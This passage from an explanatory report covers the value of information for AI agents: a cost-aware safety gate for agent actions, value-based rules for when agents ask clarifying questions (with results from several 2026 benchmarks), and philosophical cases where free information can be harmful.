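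| High | 62.8% | 0% | 100% | 28.2% |

AMV-Guard was clearly better at low and high losses. At medium losses, it accepted many more harmful actions because the estimated loss from accepting them was lower than from checking or declining. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the loss figures were right. The uncertainty rule ignored losses, so the experiment does not show how well an uncertainty trigger would work if the final decision took losses into account.

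#### AppWorld and the cost of declining

The results were weaker in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. This experiment combined all the facts behind each action into one, with a single check, so it did not test the choice among checks or the two-step scores. Across 200 episodes, AMV-Guard spent 21% less on checks than the static rule (2.090 against 2.655) and passed slightly fewer harmful actions (7.89% against 8.42%). But it had lower coverage (57.37% against 59.47%) and completed fewer tasks (28% against 30.5%). With only 100 different tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance.

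Low coverage matters because a gate that declines every action avoids all harm and needs no checks. In ToolSandbox, two thirds of the original actions were harmful, so a good gate should have stopped most of the actions. AMV-Guard let all the safe ones through, and in another 32% of cases the agent finished after feedback without needing an approved action. In the remaining 24%, the agent declined, so the user didn't get the action they had asked for.

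In AppWorld, the gate also held back about three in ten safe actions. Compared with never checking, it reduced the number of episodes with harm from 39 to 20, but completed tasks fell from 71 to 56. That is worthwhile if a harmful action means sending money to the wrong person. If a harmful action is only about as bad as an unfinished task, avoiding 19 harmful episodes barely makes up for losing 15 completed tasks, even before counting the effort of checking.

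## Language-model agents that must ask, check or act

People often give AI agents incomplete instructions. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight to London may not mention a budget, a departure time or a seat. The agent can guess and act, or it can ask first. Asking is a check that takes the user's time and patience, and the answer is the signal. AMV-Guard faced a similar choice about whether to look up stored facts, and the reinforcement learner about whether to get advice, but here the signal comes from the user.

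Designers mostly use one of three rules to decide when an agent should ask the user a question. The agent can ask whenever its confidence is below a cutoff (an uncertainty trigger). It can ask the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, and stop once it is sure enough. Or it can ask only if it expects the answer to improve its action enough to justify burdening the user (a value gate).

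Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the traveller means London, England, not London, Ontario, and has no idea whether they want an aisle or a window seat. The traveller would lose 500 from a ticket to the wrong city, 5 from the wrong seat, and 5 in time and annoyance from each question.

| Question | Expected information | Value of the answer | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle or window? | 1 bit | 2.50 | −2.50 |
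| Which London? | 0.29 bits | 25 | 20 |

An agent that picks the most informative question asks about the seat. The answer raises its confidence in the whole booking from 47.5% to 95%, so with a 90% cutoff it buys the ticket without asking about the city. An agent that uses a value gate asks only about the city.

In this example, the more informative question is worth a tenth as much as the better one. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that this fraction can be arbitrarily small, even if the agent measures information about which final choice is best and both questions use the same resources. The proof uses a similar pair of facts, one with even odds and little at stake, the other nearly certain with much more at stake.

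### Estimating the value of a question

To use a value gate, an agent needs probabilities for what the user might want and how they might answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, get both from the language model itself, with no extra training:

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
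3. For each question, it predicts how the user would answer under each possibility. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from the first step gives the chance of each answer.
4. For each possible answer, the model reads the conversation with that answer added and estimates the probabilities again.
5. The program uses these probabilities to calculate each question's net value.

The agent asks the question with the highest net value and repeats the process until no question has a positive one.

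The fourth step replaces Bayes' rule with the model's own judgement. The new probabilities may not average out to the old ones, so a question can appear valuable when it isn't. The estimate also covers only one question at a time, so it can miss questions that are more useful together than separately.

Dong and colleagues tested the gate in four domains. The agent had to identify one of 100 animals in a guessing game, with a payoff of 1 for a correct guess, and one of 15 diseases in a medical version, with a payoff of 10. In the third domain, it saw five of a user's past choices between flights and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. In the fourth, it shopped online using a request from which details such as size or colour had been removed.

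They compared the gate with four alternatives: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's confidence reached a cutoff. The next table shows results for the two guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores cover ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20 before deductions for questions.

| Cost per question | Value gate | Best alternative | Difference |
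|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (90% cutoff) | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (90% cutoff) | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (50% cutoff) | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) | −0.96 |

The paper describes the gain of 1.36 as a result for high costs, but the gate did worse than the best alternative at the two highest costs. At a cost of 0.20, it did worse even than never asking. A gate with accurate estimates would, on average, do at least as well as never asking, so this one probably overestimated the value of its questions, perhaps because of the optimizer's curse.

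The size of the gain is also uncertain. In the paper's full results for the same model and games, apparently from different runs, the gate scored 4.05 at a cost of 0.05. The best alternative, telling the model to ask when it needed to, scored 3.79, only 0.26 lower.

The results with GPT-4.1 show where a simpler rule did as well.

| Task | Cost per question | Value gate | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
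| Guessing games | 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 (up to 20 questions) |
| Guessing games | 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 (10 questions) |
| Flights | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.32 (three or four questions) |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 (two questions) |
| Shopping | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 (90% cutoff) |
| Shopping | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.54 (no questions) |

In the guessing games, asking as many questions as possible worked slightly better than the gate when the penalty per question was close to zero. In the shopping task, a 90% confidence cutoff did as well as the gate at the lower penalty, and not asking did slightly better than the gate at the higher penalty.

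These comparisons favour the alternatives, because each row uses the setting that worked best for that task and cost. No single setting was best in every case, so a designer would have to find the right one by trial and error. The gate matched or came close to the best setting, and sometimes beat it, without that search. However, it needed the payoff of a correct answer and the cost of a question in the same units, and the researchers chose those figures themselves. A hospital would have to decide how many questions it is worth asking a patient to get a correct diagnosis.

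In one pair of conversations, the gate adjusted the number of questions to the stakes, as it should. In the animal game, the agent guessed correctly after 8 questions with the gate and after 17 with the 90% cutoff. When diagnosing a patient, it reached the right diagnosis after 13 questions with the gate, but the wrong one after 9 with the cutoff. The averages fit this pattern less well. At a cost of 0.05, GPT-4.1 asked more questions with the gate than with the 90% cutoff in both games. Gemini asked fewer with the gate in both, although the reduction was much larger in the animal game, where less was at stake.

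### Facts that change the plan

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that tests whether agents ask about the missing facts that affect what they should do. Real requests also leave out facts that don't affect this, whereas in a guessing game almost anything that narrows down the answer is useful.

It consists of 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, assigning nurses and scheduling machines. The agent gets a short request and records that are incomplete or out of date. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows the missing facts but answers only specific questions. For example, the operator will answer "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" but not "Any other constraints?" The operator can send up to 15 messages, and the agent can revise a rejected plan twice.

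An optimization program, or solver, calculates how much each missing fact matters. It gives the best plan a loss of 0 and a plan that nobody could carry out a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to 1. Let $\ell_0(x)$ be the loss from plan *x* if the records are right about a fact, and $\ell_1(x)$ the loss if the operator's version is right. The regret from not knowing the fact is

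$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell_0(x),\, \ell_1(x)\}$$

This is the worst-case loss of the safest plan. It is zero if one plan is best in both cases.

Regret differs from the value of information because it doesn't depend on probabilities, but the two are closely related. Suppose the operator's version is right with probability *p*. Every plan loses at least Δ in one of the two cases, and the safest plan never loses more than Δ. The value *V* of a perfect answer, in the same units, therefore satisfies

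$$\min(p,\,1-p)\,\Delta \;\le\; V \;\le\; \Delta$$

Learning a fact has no value if its regret is zero, however unsure the agent is. If the regret is positive, learning the fact has some value unless the agent is already certain, but that value may be too little to justify asking.

In one task, the agent chooses a blend of candy ingredients from records in which two prices are out of date. At the current prices, the best possible profit is $2,800. If glucose syrup still cost what the records show, the best profit would be $3,250, but the best blend would be the same. Using the outdated syrup price therefore causes zero regret, and asking about the price would not recover the $450 difference.

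If maltose still cost what the records show, a different blend would give the best profit, $5,110. The regret from not knowing the maltose price is 0.093, so the safest blend can fall short of the best one by 9.3%. Even here, most of the fall in profit is unavoidable. An agent that chose its questions by how much the answers would change its profit forecast would overrate the importance of asking about either price. The glucose price could matter to a manufacturer who was also deciding whether to make the candy at all, but the task doesn't offer that option.

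#### When regret depends on the other facts

The regret from not knowing one fact can depend on what else the agent knows, so the solver calculates it twice, once for an agent that has only the records and once for an agent that knows every other missing fact. The table gives three facts from a task in which two vehicles take passengers from door to door.

| Missing fact | Regret with only the records | Regret with all other facts known |
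|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

Vehicle 1's return time matters a great deal at first, but hardly at all once the other facts have changed the plan. The ride limit doesn't matter at first, because an agent that knows only the records would choose a plan that satisfies it, or could do so at no loss. It starts to matter only once other facts rule that plan out. An agent whose gate valued each question only once, at the start, would never ask about the ride limit.

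The third fact is a control, which Tang and colleagues call a twin. It has the same form as the first and sounds just as important, but it doesn't change which plan is best. Of the benchmark's 235 missing facts, 95 are twins.

#### What the agents asked

Four language models each attempted every task once, with a simulated operator. The table shows which facts they uncovered before submitting their first plan, and the average loss from that plan. The last column gives the loss when the same model received all the facts at the start.

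| Agent | Questions per task | Plan-changing facts uncovered | Twins uncovered | Loss from first plan | Loss when told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The three agents that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the plan-changing facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. The operator volunteered some of these facts. Counting only facts that the agents asked about, the ranges were 36% to 39% for plan-changing facts and 27% to 31% for twins. On 17 of the larger tasks, the preference for useful facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on those 17 and uncovered 37% of the plan-changing facts and 39% of the twins.

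Missing information did much more damage than poor planning. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, which planned almost perfectly when given all the facts, produced a first plan that was impossible to carry out on 58% of the tasks when it lacked some of them.

The comparison with twins is a little unfair to the agents, however, because the solver determines whether a fact matters from its actual value, which the agent can't know before asking. Vehicle 2's return time makes no difference because it is 10:40, but it could have been 9:00, which might have ruled out the best plan. The ideal rate of asking about twins is therefore above zero, but it should still be well below the rate for plan-changing facts if the agent can use its own solver to check which changes would alter its plan.

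None of the agents followed an explicit rule for choosing questions. The results show that current models don't come close to behaving like a value gate on their own, but they don't show how well an agent with such a gate would perform. Tang and colleagues suggest testing an agent that ranks its questions by regret.

The agents recovered partly by submitting a bad plan and learning from its rejection. After up to two revisions, the average loss of GLM-5.3 Flash fell from 0.98 to 0.62, even though it had asked almost nothing. How much a rejection helps depends on who gives it. In 79 sessions with 19 people playing the operator, 43% of replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. The researchers therefore adjusted the simulated operator in the main experiment to answer more like people, and it left out the fact 48% of the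 time.

### Training agents to ask informative questions

Information gain is easier to use as a training signal than decision value. A designer who knows the correct answer to each training example can measure how much a question helped the model towards that answer, without having to quantify how bad each mistake would be. Two research groups trained agents this way in 2026, with good results.

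Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a larger agent. Let *G* be a text describing the user's true goal, *L* its length in tokens (words or parts of words), *x* the conversation so far, *Q* a question and *A* its answer. The reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\Big]$$

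The reward for a question is positive if the answer raises the probability the model assigns to the true goal. The reward is zero if the model asks nothing, and it can be negative if the question only adds distracting text.

They tested the model on simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with them, and the conversations were only 0.3 steps longer. A larger model without this training lowered the rate slightly, to 23.0%. In tests with one agent, training cut the small model's questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task and raised the success rate from 14.9% to 17.8%. That agent's success rate was only 18% when it was told the user's full goal at the start, so the trained model achieved nearly all the improvement that could be expected from asking questions.

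Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used a similar reward for answering questions about tables and documents. A user might ask for a company's "operating loss carryforward" when the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The reward for a clarifying question is how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. The agent also gets a bonus for asking about requests labeled ambiguous, and a penalty for asking about requests labeled clear or failing to ask about ambiguous ones.

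The next table shows how removing each part affects the agent's score on a set of financial questions. The score measures how closely the agent's answers match the correct ones, with a maximum of 1.

| Training | Score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without information gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the ambiguity labels | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
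| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Information gain mostly improved the questions, while the agent learned when to ask from the labels. Because only about 16% of the requests were ambiguous, even the full version asked many unnecessary questions, and roughly six in ten of the requests it asked about were already clear. The score doesn't count the burden that the unnecessary questions put on users.

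#### Can these tests separate information from value?

A test of whether information gain is as good a guide as decision value needs cases where the two disagree. It could include facts about the user that don't change what the agent should do, or mistakes with very different consequences.

Neither study has much of this. In the financial questions, the missing year determines the answer and all wrong answers count about the same, so the information gained about the correct answer is close to its decision value. The customer service tasks measure whether questions lead to better actions, which many tests of question quality do not. But they have no equivalent of Ask2Decide's twins, and a failed task counts the same however much harm the mistake would do. The reward also gives every part of the goal equal weight, so a question about a detail that affects nothing could receive as much reward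 as one about which order to cancel.

The results therefore show that information gain is a good training signal when most of the missing facts matter about equally, but not that it would lead an agent to ask about the right London. Deng and colleagues do allow for a value gate, since they say the agent or a separate controller should weigh a question's expected benefit against the burden on the user.

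A program for a version of the game Battleship combines the two approaches. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025), players choose on each turn whether to shoot at a square or ask a partner a yes-or-no question. The program finds the most informative question, but asks it only if the expected chance of a hit afterwards, discounted for the delay, is higher than the chance of a hit now. Together with better choices of questions and shots, this rule raised the win rate of a weak model, Llama 4 Scout, against human players from 8% to 82%. The rule can still overlook a question that is less informative but more useful for the next shot.

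### The three rules with the same beliefs

In most of these studies, the methods differ in too many ways to show which rule is better. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares a value gate, an information-gain rule and an entropy cutoff more directly, using the same method for all three to estimate what a user meant by an ambiguous question. The value gate and the information-gain rule also account for how much users would have to read and write.

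With GPT-5.4-mini, all three rules led to answers of similar quality, but the value gate asked the fewest questions, and the other two asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many. With a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the best average correctness score was 0.553 for the value gate and 0.540 for the information-gain rule, with both asking between five and six questions. The difference is small, but the whole range of scores was narrow. Models that answered immediately scored between 0.50 and 0.56, and models that saw the correct answer and put it in their own words scored only about 0.62.

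The rules differed more when users could correct a wrong answer. The chance to correct mistakes makes asking less valuable, because acting also produces information. If the traveller could cancel a wrong ticket at once and lose only 10 in time and trouble, asking which London they meant would be worth 0.50 instead of 25, and the agent should book the more likely one.

In this version, the information-gain rule scored highest, at 0.58 compared with 0.57 for the value gate. But it averaged 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation, while the gate averaged 3.6. The entropy cutoff averaged 12 and scored lower than the gate. Of the methods tested with the smaller model, only the value gate asked for less of the user's help in total when corrections were possible. Subtracting more than about 0.002 from the correctness score for each question or correction moves the gate from second place to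 first.

The same gate also did well at planning household tasks for users with unstated preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The users in both experiments were language models, which may be more patient and consistent than people.

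### How the value of asking changes during a task

In long tasks, an agent must also decide when to ask. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 steps building a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones. The agent was just as unsure at the second step as at the thirtieth, but an answer at the thirtieth could save much less of its work.

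They model this by the share of the agent's work so far that depends on the missing fact, *C*(*t*), where *t* is the point it has reached. If the agent can't undo that work, then

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,\big(1 - C(t)\big)$$

To measure the effect, they removed details from 84 tasks and gave those details back to the agents at fixed points. The table shows results from one set of tasks using software tools. Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

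| When the agent learned the missing detail | Goal of the task | Which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal 10% of the way through a task was worth almost as much as learning it at the start, but it was worth little by halfway and nothing by 70%. Information about which data to use lost value more gradually, perhaps because the agents could work out some of it by exploring. Some of these figures come from only a few tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

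An agent that learned very late which data to use did worse than one that never found out, probably because it tried to act on the information instead of ignoring it and spoiled work that was good enough. An uncertainty trigger can make this more likely, because it may prompt a question near the end of a task as readily as at the beginning.

Three models from 2025 all missed the best time to ask about the goal when left to decide for themselves. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, first asking about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

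## When one decision-maker should refuse free information or want useless information

In the long tasks that Gulati and colleagues studied, agents that learned very late which data to use did worse than agents that never found out. Good's theorem rules out such harm from free information only if the chooser meets certain conditions, which people and programs often fail to meet.

The value gate can still work when the theorem fails, since it rejects any free check with a negative value. But the usual formula for the value of information never gives a negative number, because it assumes that the chooser will respond correctly to every result and that looking changes nothing else. A gate that uses this formula will accept harmful checks when those assumptions are false.

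### When looking spoils the outcome

In Schwarz's example, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first read a summary that reveals the novel's villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 unspoiled and 2 spoiled, and the biography is worth 6. Without the summary, the reader picks the novel and gets 10. After reading it, the reader picks the biography and gets 6, so the summary has a value of −4.

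Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, reply to a similar case that the information is not free, because reading a mystery is a different experience once you know the answer. This reply preserves the theorem by narrowing what counts as free. The gate handles the case without that narrowing, provided that the reader values the novel at 2 after the summary.

Schwarz thinks the example points to a wider problem with the standard proof, which ignores that anyone who discovers a fact also learns that they now know it. The reader learns who the villain is and also learns that they now know, and the second fact ruins the book. This omission is usually harmless because few payoffs depend on whether the chooser knows something.

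### Doubting one's own reasoning

Whitmeyer's examples showed that overreacting to a signal can leave a decision-maker worse off. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that the mere possibility of overreacting can be a good reason to refuse information.

Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin, or decline to bet, and she can see the first toss for free. She doesn't know whether the coin is biased, and thinks the second toss has a 2/3 chance of matching the first. She can bet on either heads or tails. A small bet wins or loses 1, and a large bet wins 2 or loses 10. Without looking, she can expect no more than 0. If she looks and updates correctly, she makes a small bet on a match, which is worth 1/3 on average.

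But Ann knows that people read too much into streaks. If she became 95% sure of a match, she would make the large bet, which she now expects to lose 2. (Neth has her become 90% sure, but at that level the two bets look equally good.) If ε is the probability that she overreacts, looking is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1-\varepsilon) - 2\varepsilon$$

which is negative when ε is above 1/7.

Neth argues that Ann need not be irrational, because she may update perfectly every time. She only lacks certainty that she will, just as someone can plan to run ten kilometres while doubting that they will finish.

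Neth's corrected value of information uses the actions the chooser expects to take instead of the best ones:

$$V = \sum_s P(s)\sum_a P(a \text{ chosen} \mid s)\;\mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid s] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

This version assumes that the chooser's errors are unrelated to which action is better. Under that assumption, Neth proves that self-doubt can never raise the value of information. He also proves that any chance of failing to follow Bayes' rule, however small, makes free information harmful for some set of bets.

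For example, a free inspection that is 70% accurate is worthless to the buyer with a prior of 0.5, so that buyer has reason to refuse it if there is even a slight risk that a pass will wrongly persuade them to accept.

Neth uses the same idea to explain why teachers mark essays without seeing the names and why some investors avoid checking their shares every day. A teacher who knows that a student got an A last time may give that fact too much weight. People could also avoid information for other reasons, such as fear of bad news, and Neth does not claim to have ruled these out.

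### A glance at an unmarked clock

Even a chooser who is sure of updating correctly can have trouble if their observations are inexact. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position. If it points to 53, they learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

Suppose someone can buy a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if a clock hand's position is odd, or a similar ticket for even. Before they look, each ticket is worth 50 cents, so they should buy neither. If they glance at the hand when it points to 53, they can only narrow its position to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the even ticket now seems worth 67 cents, and they buy it and lose. When the position is even, they buy the odd ticket and lose for the same reason. They can therefore foresee that looking will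 cost them 60 cents.

One objection is that the decision-maker could notice that the even ticket looks attractive and conclude that the position is odd. Ahmed and Salow answer with a variant in which the hand stays visible slightly longer at odd positions. The decision-maker can't notice the extra time, but it lets them identify the position exactly. The odd ticket then always looks better, so noticing this reveals nothing about the position, and looking at the hand still loses 10 cents on average.

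Another objection is that a glance would make the middle position seem much more likely than its neighbours. If the person gave the middle position a probability of 80%, they would buy the right ticket. Ahmed and Salow show that the problem remains, at a suitable ticket price, as long as each neighbour gets more than 25%. It is unclear whether human sight works this way, but it only has to be possible for them to show that the theorem is not obvious.

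The theorem fails here because the possible observations overlap, so they are not separate answers to one question. A gate that predicts which ticket the person will buy and how much that ticket will pay still gives the right advice.

### When the decision to look is itself evidence

Schwarz's other cases involve someone who has predicted the chooser's behaviour. In one, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks you would pick without guidance. You can pick now, or first read a note that names the box with the money and is 90% likely to be right. If you trust the psychologist's prediction, you should pick without reading, because you will get the $1, whereas following the note would get you 90 cents on average.

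Because you don't know which box has the money, the usual formula values picking now at 50 cents and the note at +40 cents, when the note actually costs you 10 cents. A less contrived example is a friend who hides a present in the first place you would look. A stranger's fairly reliable tip about where it is could only lead you away from it.

In another case, whether you check matters even though the result is irrelevant. Before choosing a black or a white box, you can look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected you to look, the black box holds $1 and the white box is empty. Otherwise, the white box holds $2 and the black box is empty. You think the two predictions are equally likely.

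Without looking, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you become confident that the predictor expected you to look, so you take the black box. Since looking can't change what the predictor has already done, taking the black box is worth only 50 cents by your original probabilities.

That last step relies on causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would indicate, has its own exception in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take an open box containing $1,000.

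Suppose you can look inside the closed box before choosing. Whatever you saw, you would take both boxes, since that always brings $1,000 more. The predictor would have foreseen this, so deciding to look indicates that the closed box is empty. An evidential decision theorist should therefore refuse to look and take only the closed box. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes anyway and has no reason to refuse.

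These cases break the assumption that the chances of each state are the same whether or not the chooser checks. The idea behind the gate, comparing the results of checking and not checking, still holds. But the chooser has to work out each result separately, and the two decision theories disagree about how.

### Weighing risk differently

Expected utility theory lets people be cautious by valuing each additional unit of money less. Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) also lets them be cautious by giving extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. To value a gamble, a person starts with the worst payoff, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. For a cautious person, this weight could be the square of the probability.

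If a buyer of this kind is 80% sure that a shipment is sound, accepting it has a risk-weighted value of −300 + 0.8² × 400 = −44. The table compares this with a free 70% inspection.

| Plan | Expected payoff | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| Reject now | 0 | 0 |
| Accept now | 20 | −44 |
| Inspect, accept only after a pass | 38 | −3.6 |

The cautious buyer should reject the shipment now and refuse the free inspection. If the shipment passed, it would be 90% likely to be sound, and accepting it would have a risk-weighted value of about 26, so the buyer knows they would accept it. But judged before the inspection, the plan to inspect and accept after a pass is slightly worse than rejecting now. The evaluations differ because a gain of 100 has a 56% chance at the start, which gets a weight of 0.31, but a 90% chance after a pass, which gets a weight of 0.82.

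Whether this caution is rational is disputed. Ahmed and Salow discuss a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and people choose between two gambles:

- $5 million if the number is between 2 and 11
- $1 million if it is between 1 and 11

Most people prefer the first gamble. If both gambles also pay $1 million for every number above 11, the second becomes a certain $1 million, and most people switch to it. The switch violates expected utility theory, because the change adds the same payoffs to both gambles.

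Suppose that, before choosing, people can learn whether the number is above 11. If it isn't, the added prizes no longer matter, so the two choices become identical. Whichever gamble someone then prefers, they will go against one of their original choices. They would therefore rather not find out in at least one of the two situations.

Critics say that such a person could pay a bookmaker $1 to withhold free information. Defenders reply that few such bookmakers exist, and that expected utility theory has odd results too. Under that theory, a risk-averse person who always refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 must also refuse an even chance of winning any amount, however large, or losing $1,000. Ahmed and Salow don't take a side. According to Neth, Buchak regards the refusal of free information as a serious drawback of her theory.

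*Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* (Kinney and Bright, 2021) applies the theory to privileged people who avoid learning about social inequality. It cites a 2016 poll in which 88% of Black Americans, but only 50% of white Americans, thought police treated Black people less fairly than white people. Neth suggests that doubts about updating could also explain such avoidance. The poll shows a difference in beliefs, but it can't show whether people were avoiding information or which explanation is right.

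The gate, as this report defines it, fails for the cautious buyer because it adds up expected payoffs. At a fee of 5, a buyer who followed it would pay for an inspection they do not want even for free. The buyer could instead use a similar rule that compares the risk-weighted values of the two plans.

### When probabilities are ranges

Some philosophers think that a person with little evidence should have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Bradley and Steele show how such a range can make free information unwelcome. In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn a marble is drawn from. You can bet that it will be black, winning 3 if right and losing 1 if wrong.

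The chance of black is exactly 50%, so the bet is worth 1 on average. If you first learn which urn the coin picked, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. Philosophers call this widening "dilation", and it happens here whichever urn it is.

Your next step should depend on your decision rule. Under a maximin rule, you choose the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest. With this rule, you would decline the bet after learning the urn and get 0, so you should be willing to pay almost 1 not to learn it.

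Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* gets a similar result with a football bet. He puts the chance that Germany wins the next World Cup between 10% and 90%. A fair coin toss has no connection with the tournament, so the chance that Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or that neither happens, is exactly 50%. An even bet of €1 on this combined event has an expected payoff of €0. Once the bettor sees the coin, the event's probability ranges from 10% to 90%, and the bet's lowest expected payoff is −€0.80. If the only alternative to the bet is to pay €0.50, a maximin chooser pays it and would have done better not to see the coin.

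Bradley and Steele compare the range of probabilities to a committee. One member is sure that all the black marbles are in the first urn, and another is sure that they are all in the second. Each would like to learn which urn the coin picked if they could then decide alone. But each knows that the committee, which follows maximin, will decline the bet whatever it learns, so they agree not to look.

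Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better according to every member. After learning the urn, the committee could then either bet or decline. For the member who thinks the black marbles are in the first urn, learning could lead to an average payoff of −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on what the committee does. Not learning leads to 1. Neither clearly beats the other, so the rule allows both. Bradley and Steele prove that their rule never requires people to refuse free information or pay to avoid it, though it sometimes permits them to.

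This is the most serious exception for the gate, which needs one number to compare with the cost. Maximin gives learning the urn a single value, −1. Under the permissive rule, the value ranges from −1.5 to 0.5 for that one committee member, so the gate doesn't settle whether to check. Choosing a single probability would give one value, but Bradley and Steele consider giving up ranges a last resort.

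### Choosing the response in advance

In several of these cases, looking is harmful because the chooser will respond in a way they would not choose now. Ahmed and Salow therefore propose Conditionality, a weaker principle than Good's. It says that a rational person will make their action depend on the answer to a question whenever they can do so for free. They can do this without learning the answer, for example by programming a computer to place a bet according to a fact they never see.

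The principle is hard to deny because one available plan is to take the same action whatever the answer, as in the proof of Good's theorem. Unlike that proof, this argument requires only that people rank their options consistently, and it works for many alternatives to expected utility theory.

If the person in that example had a machine that could read the clock exactly, they could buy the odd ticket at odd positions and the even ticket at even ones, gaining 40 cents every time. Ann could limit herself to a small bet. The cautious buyer could tell an assistant to reject the shipment regardless of the inspection result, and the urn bettor could commit to betting on black whichever way the coin lands.

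Someone who distrusts their reaction to a medical test can do something similar by writing down beforehand what they will do after each result. This helps only if they stick to the plan.

The exceptions also affect an argument about which theory of choice is correct. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld ask whether a good theory should ever allow people to pay to avoid free data. The only theory they know of that never allows this is expected utility theory with a single probability distribution of a standard kind. Neth replies that even under this theory, Ann should refuse free information once her self-doubt is taken into account. If so, the fact that a rival theory allows people to refuse information is much weaker evidence against it.

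### Wanting to know when nothing depends on it

People also want information that they can't use. Someone may want to know how a magic trick works, whether an old friend is still alive, or how the universe began. Nothing is irrational about paying for this. If knowing has an expected benefit *B* of its own, the chooser should check when

$$V + B > c$$

*B* belongs in the payoff, but it is separate from *V*, the value of making a better choice.

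Relief from worry is a more complicated benefit because the news may be bad. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having an illness that doctors can't treat, and a perfect test is available. The table shows three ways worry might depend on the probability of illness, *p*.

| Worry | Before the test | Average after the test | Benefit of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100*p* | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 100*p* + 100*p*(1 − *p*) | 36 | 20 | 16 |
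| 100*p*² | 4 | 20 | −16 |

The first patient worries in proportion to the risk, so good and bad news cancel on average. The second also suffers from not knowing and should pay up to 16 for the test. The third hardly thinks about small risks and is better off without the test.

An uncertainty trigger is right for the second patient. No treatment depends on the result, so the test's whole benefit is 100 times the variance, and the patient should take it whenever the variance exceeds one hundredth of the fee. A value gate that includes the benefit of knowing leads to the same decision. The trigger therefore suits people who dislike uncertainty itself, but its cutoff should depend on how strongly they dislike it.

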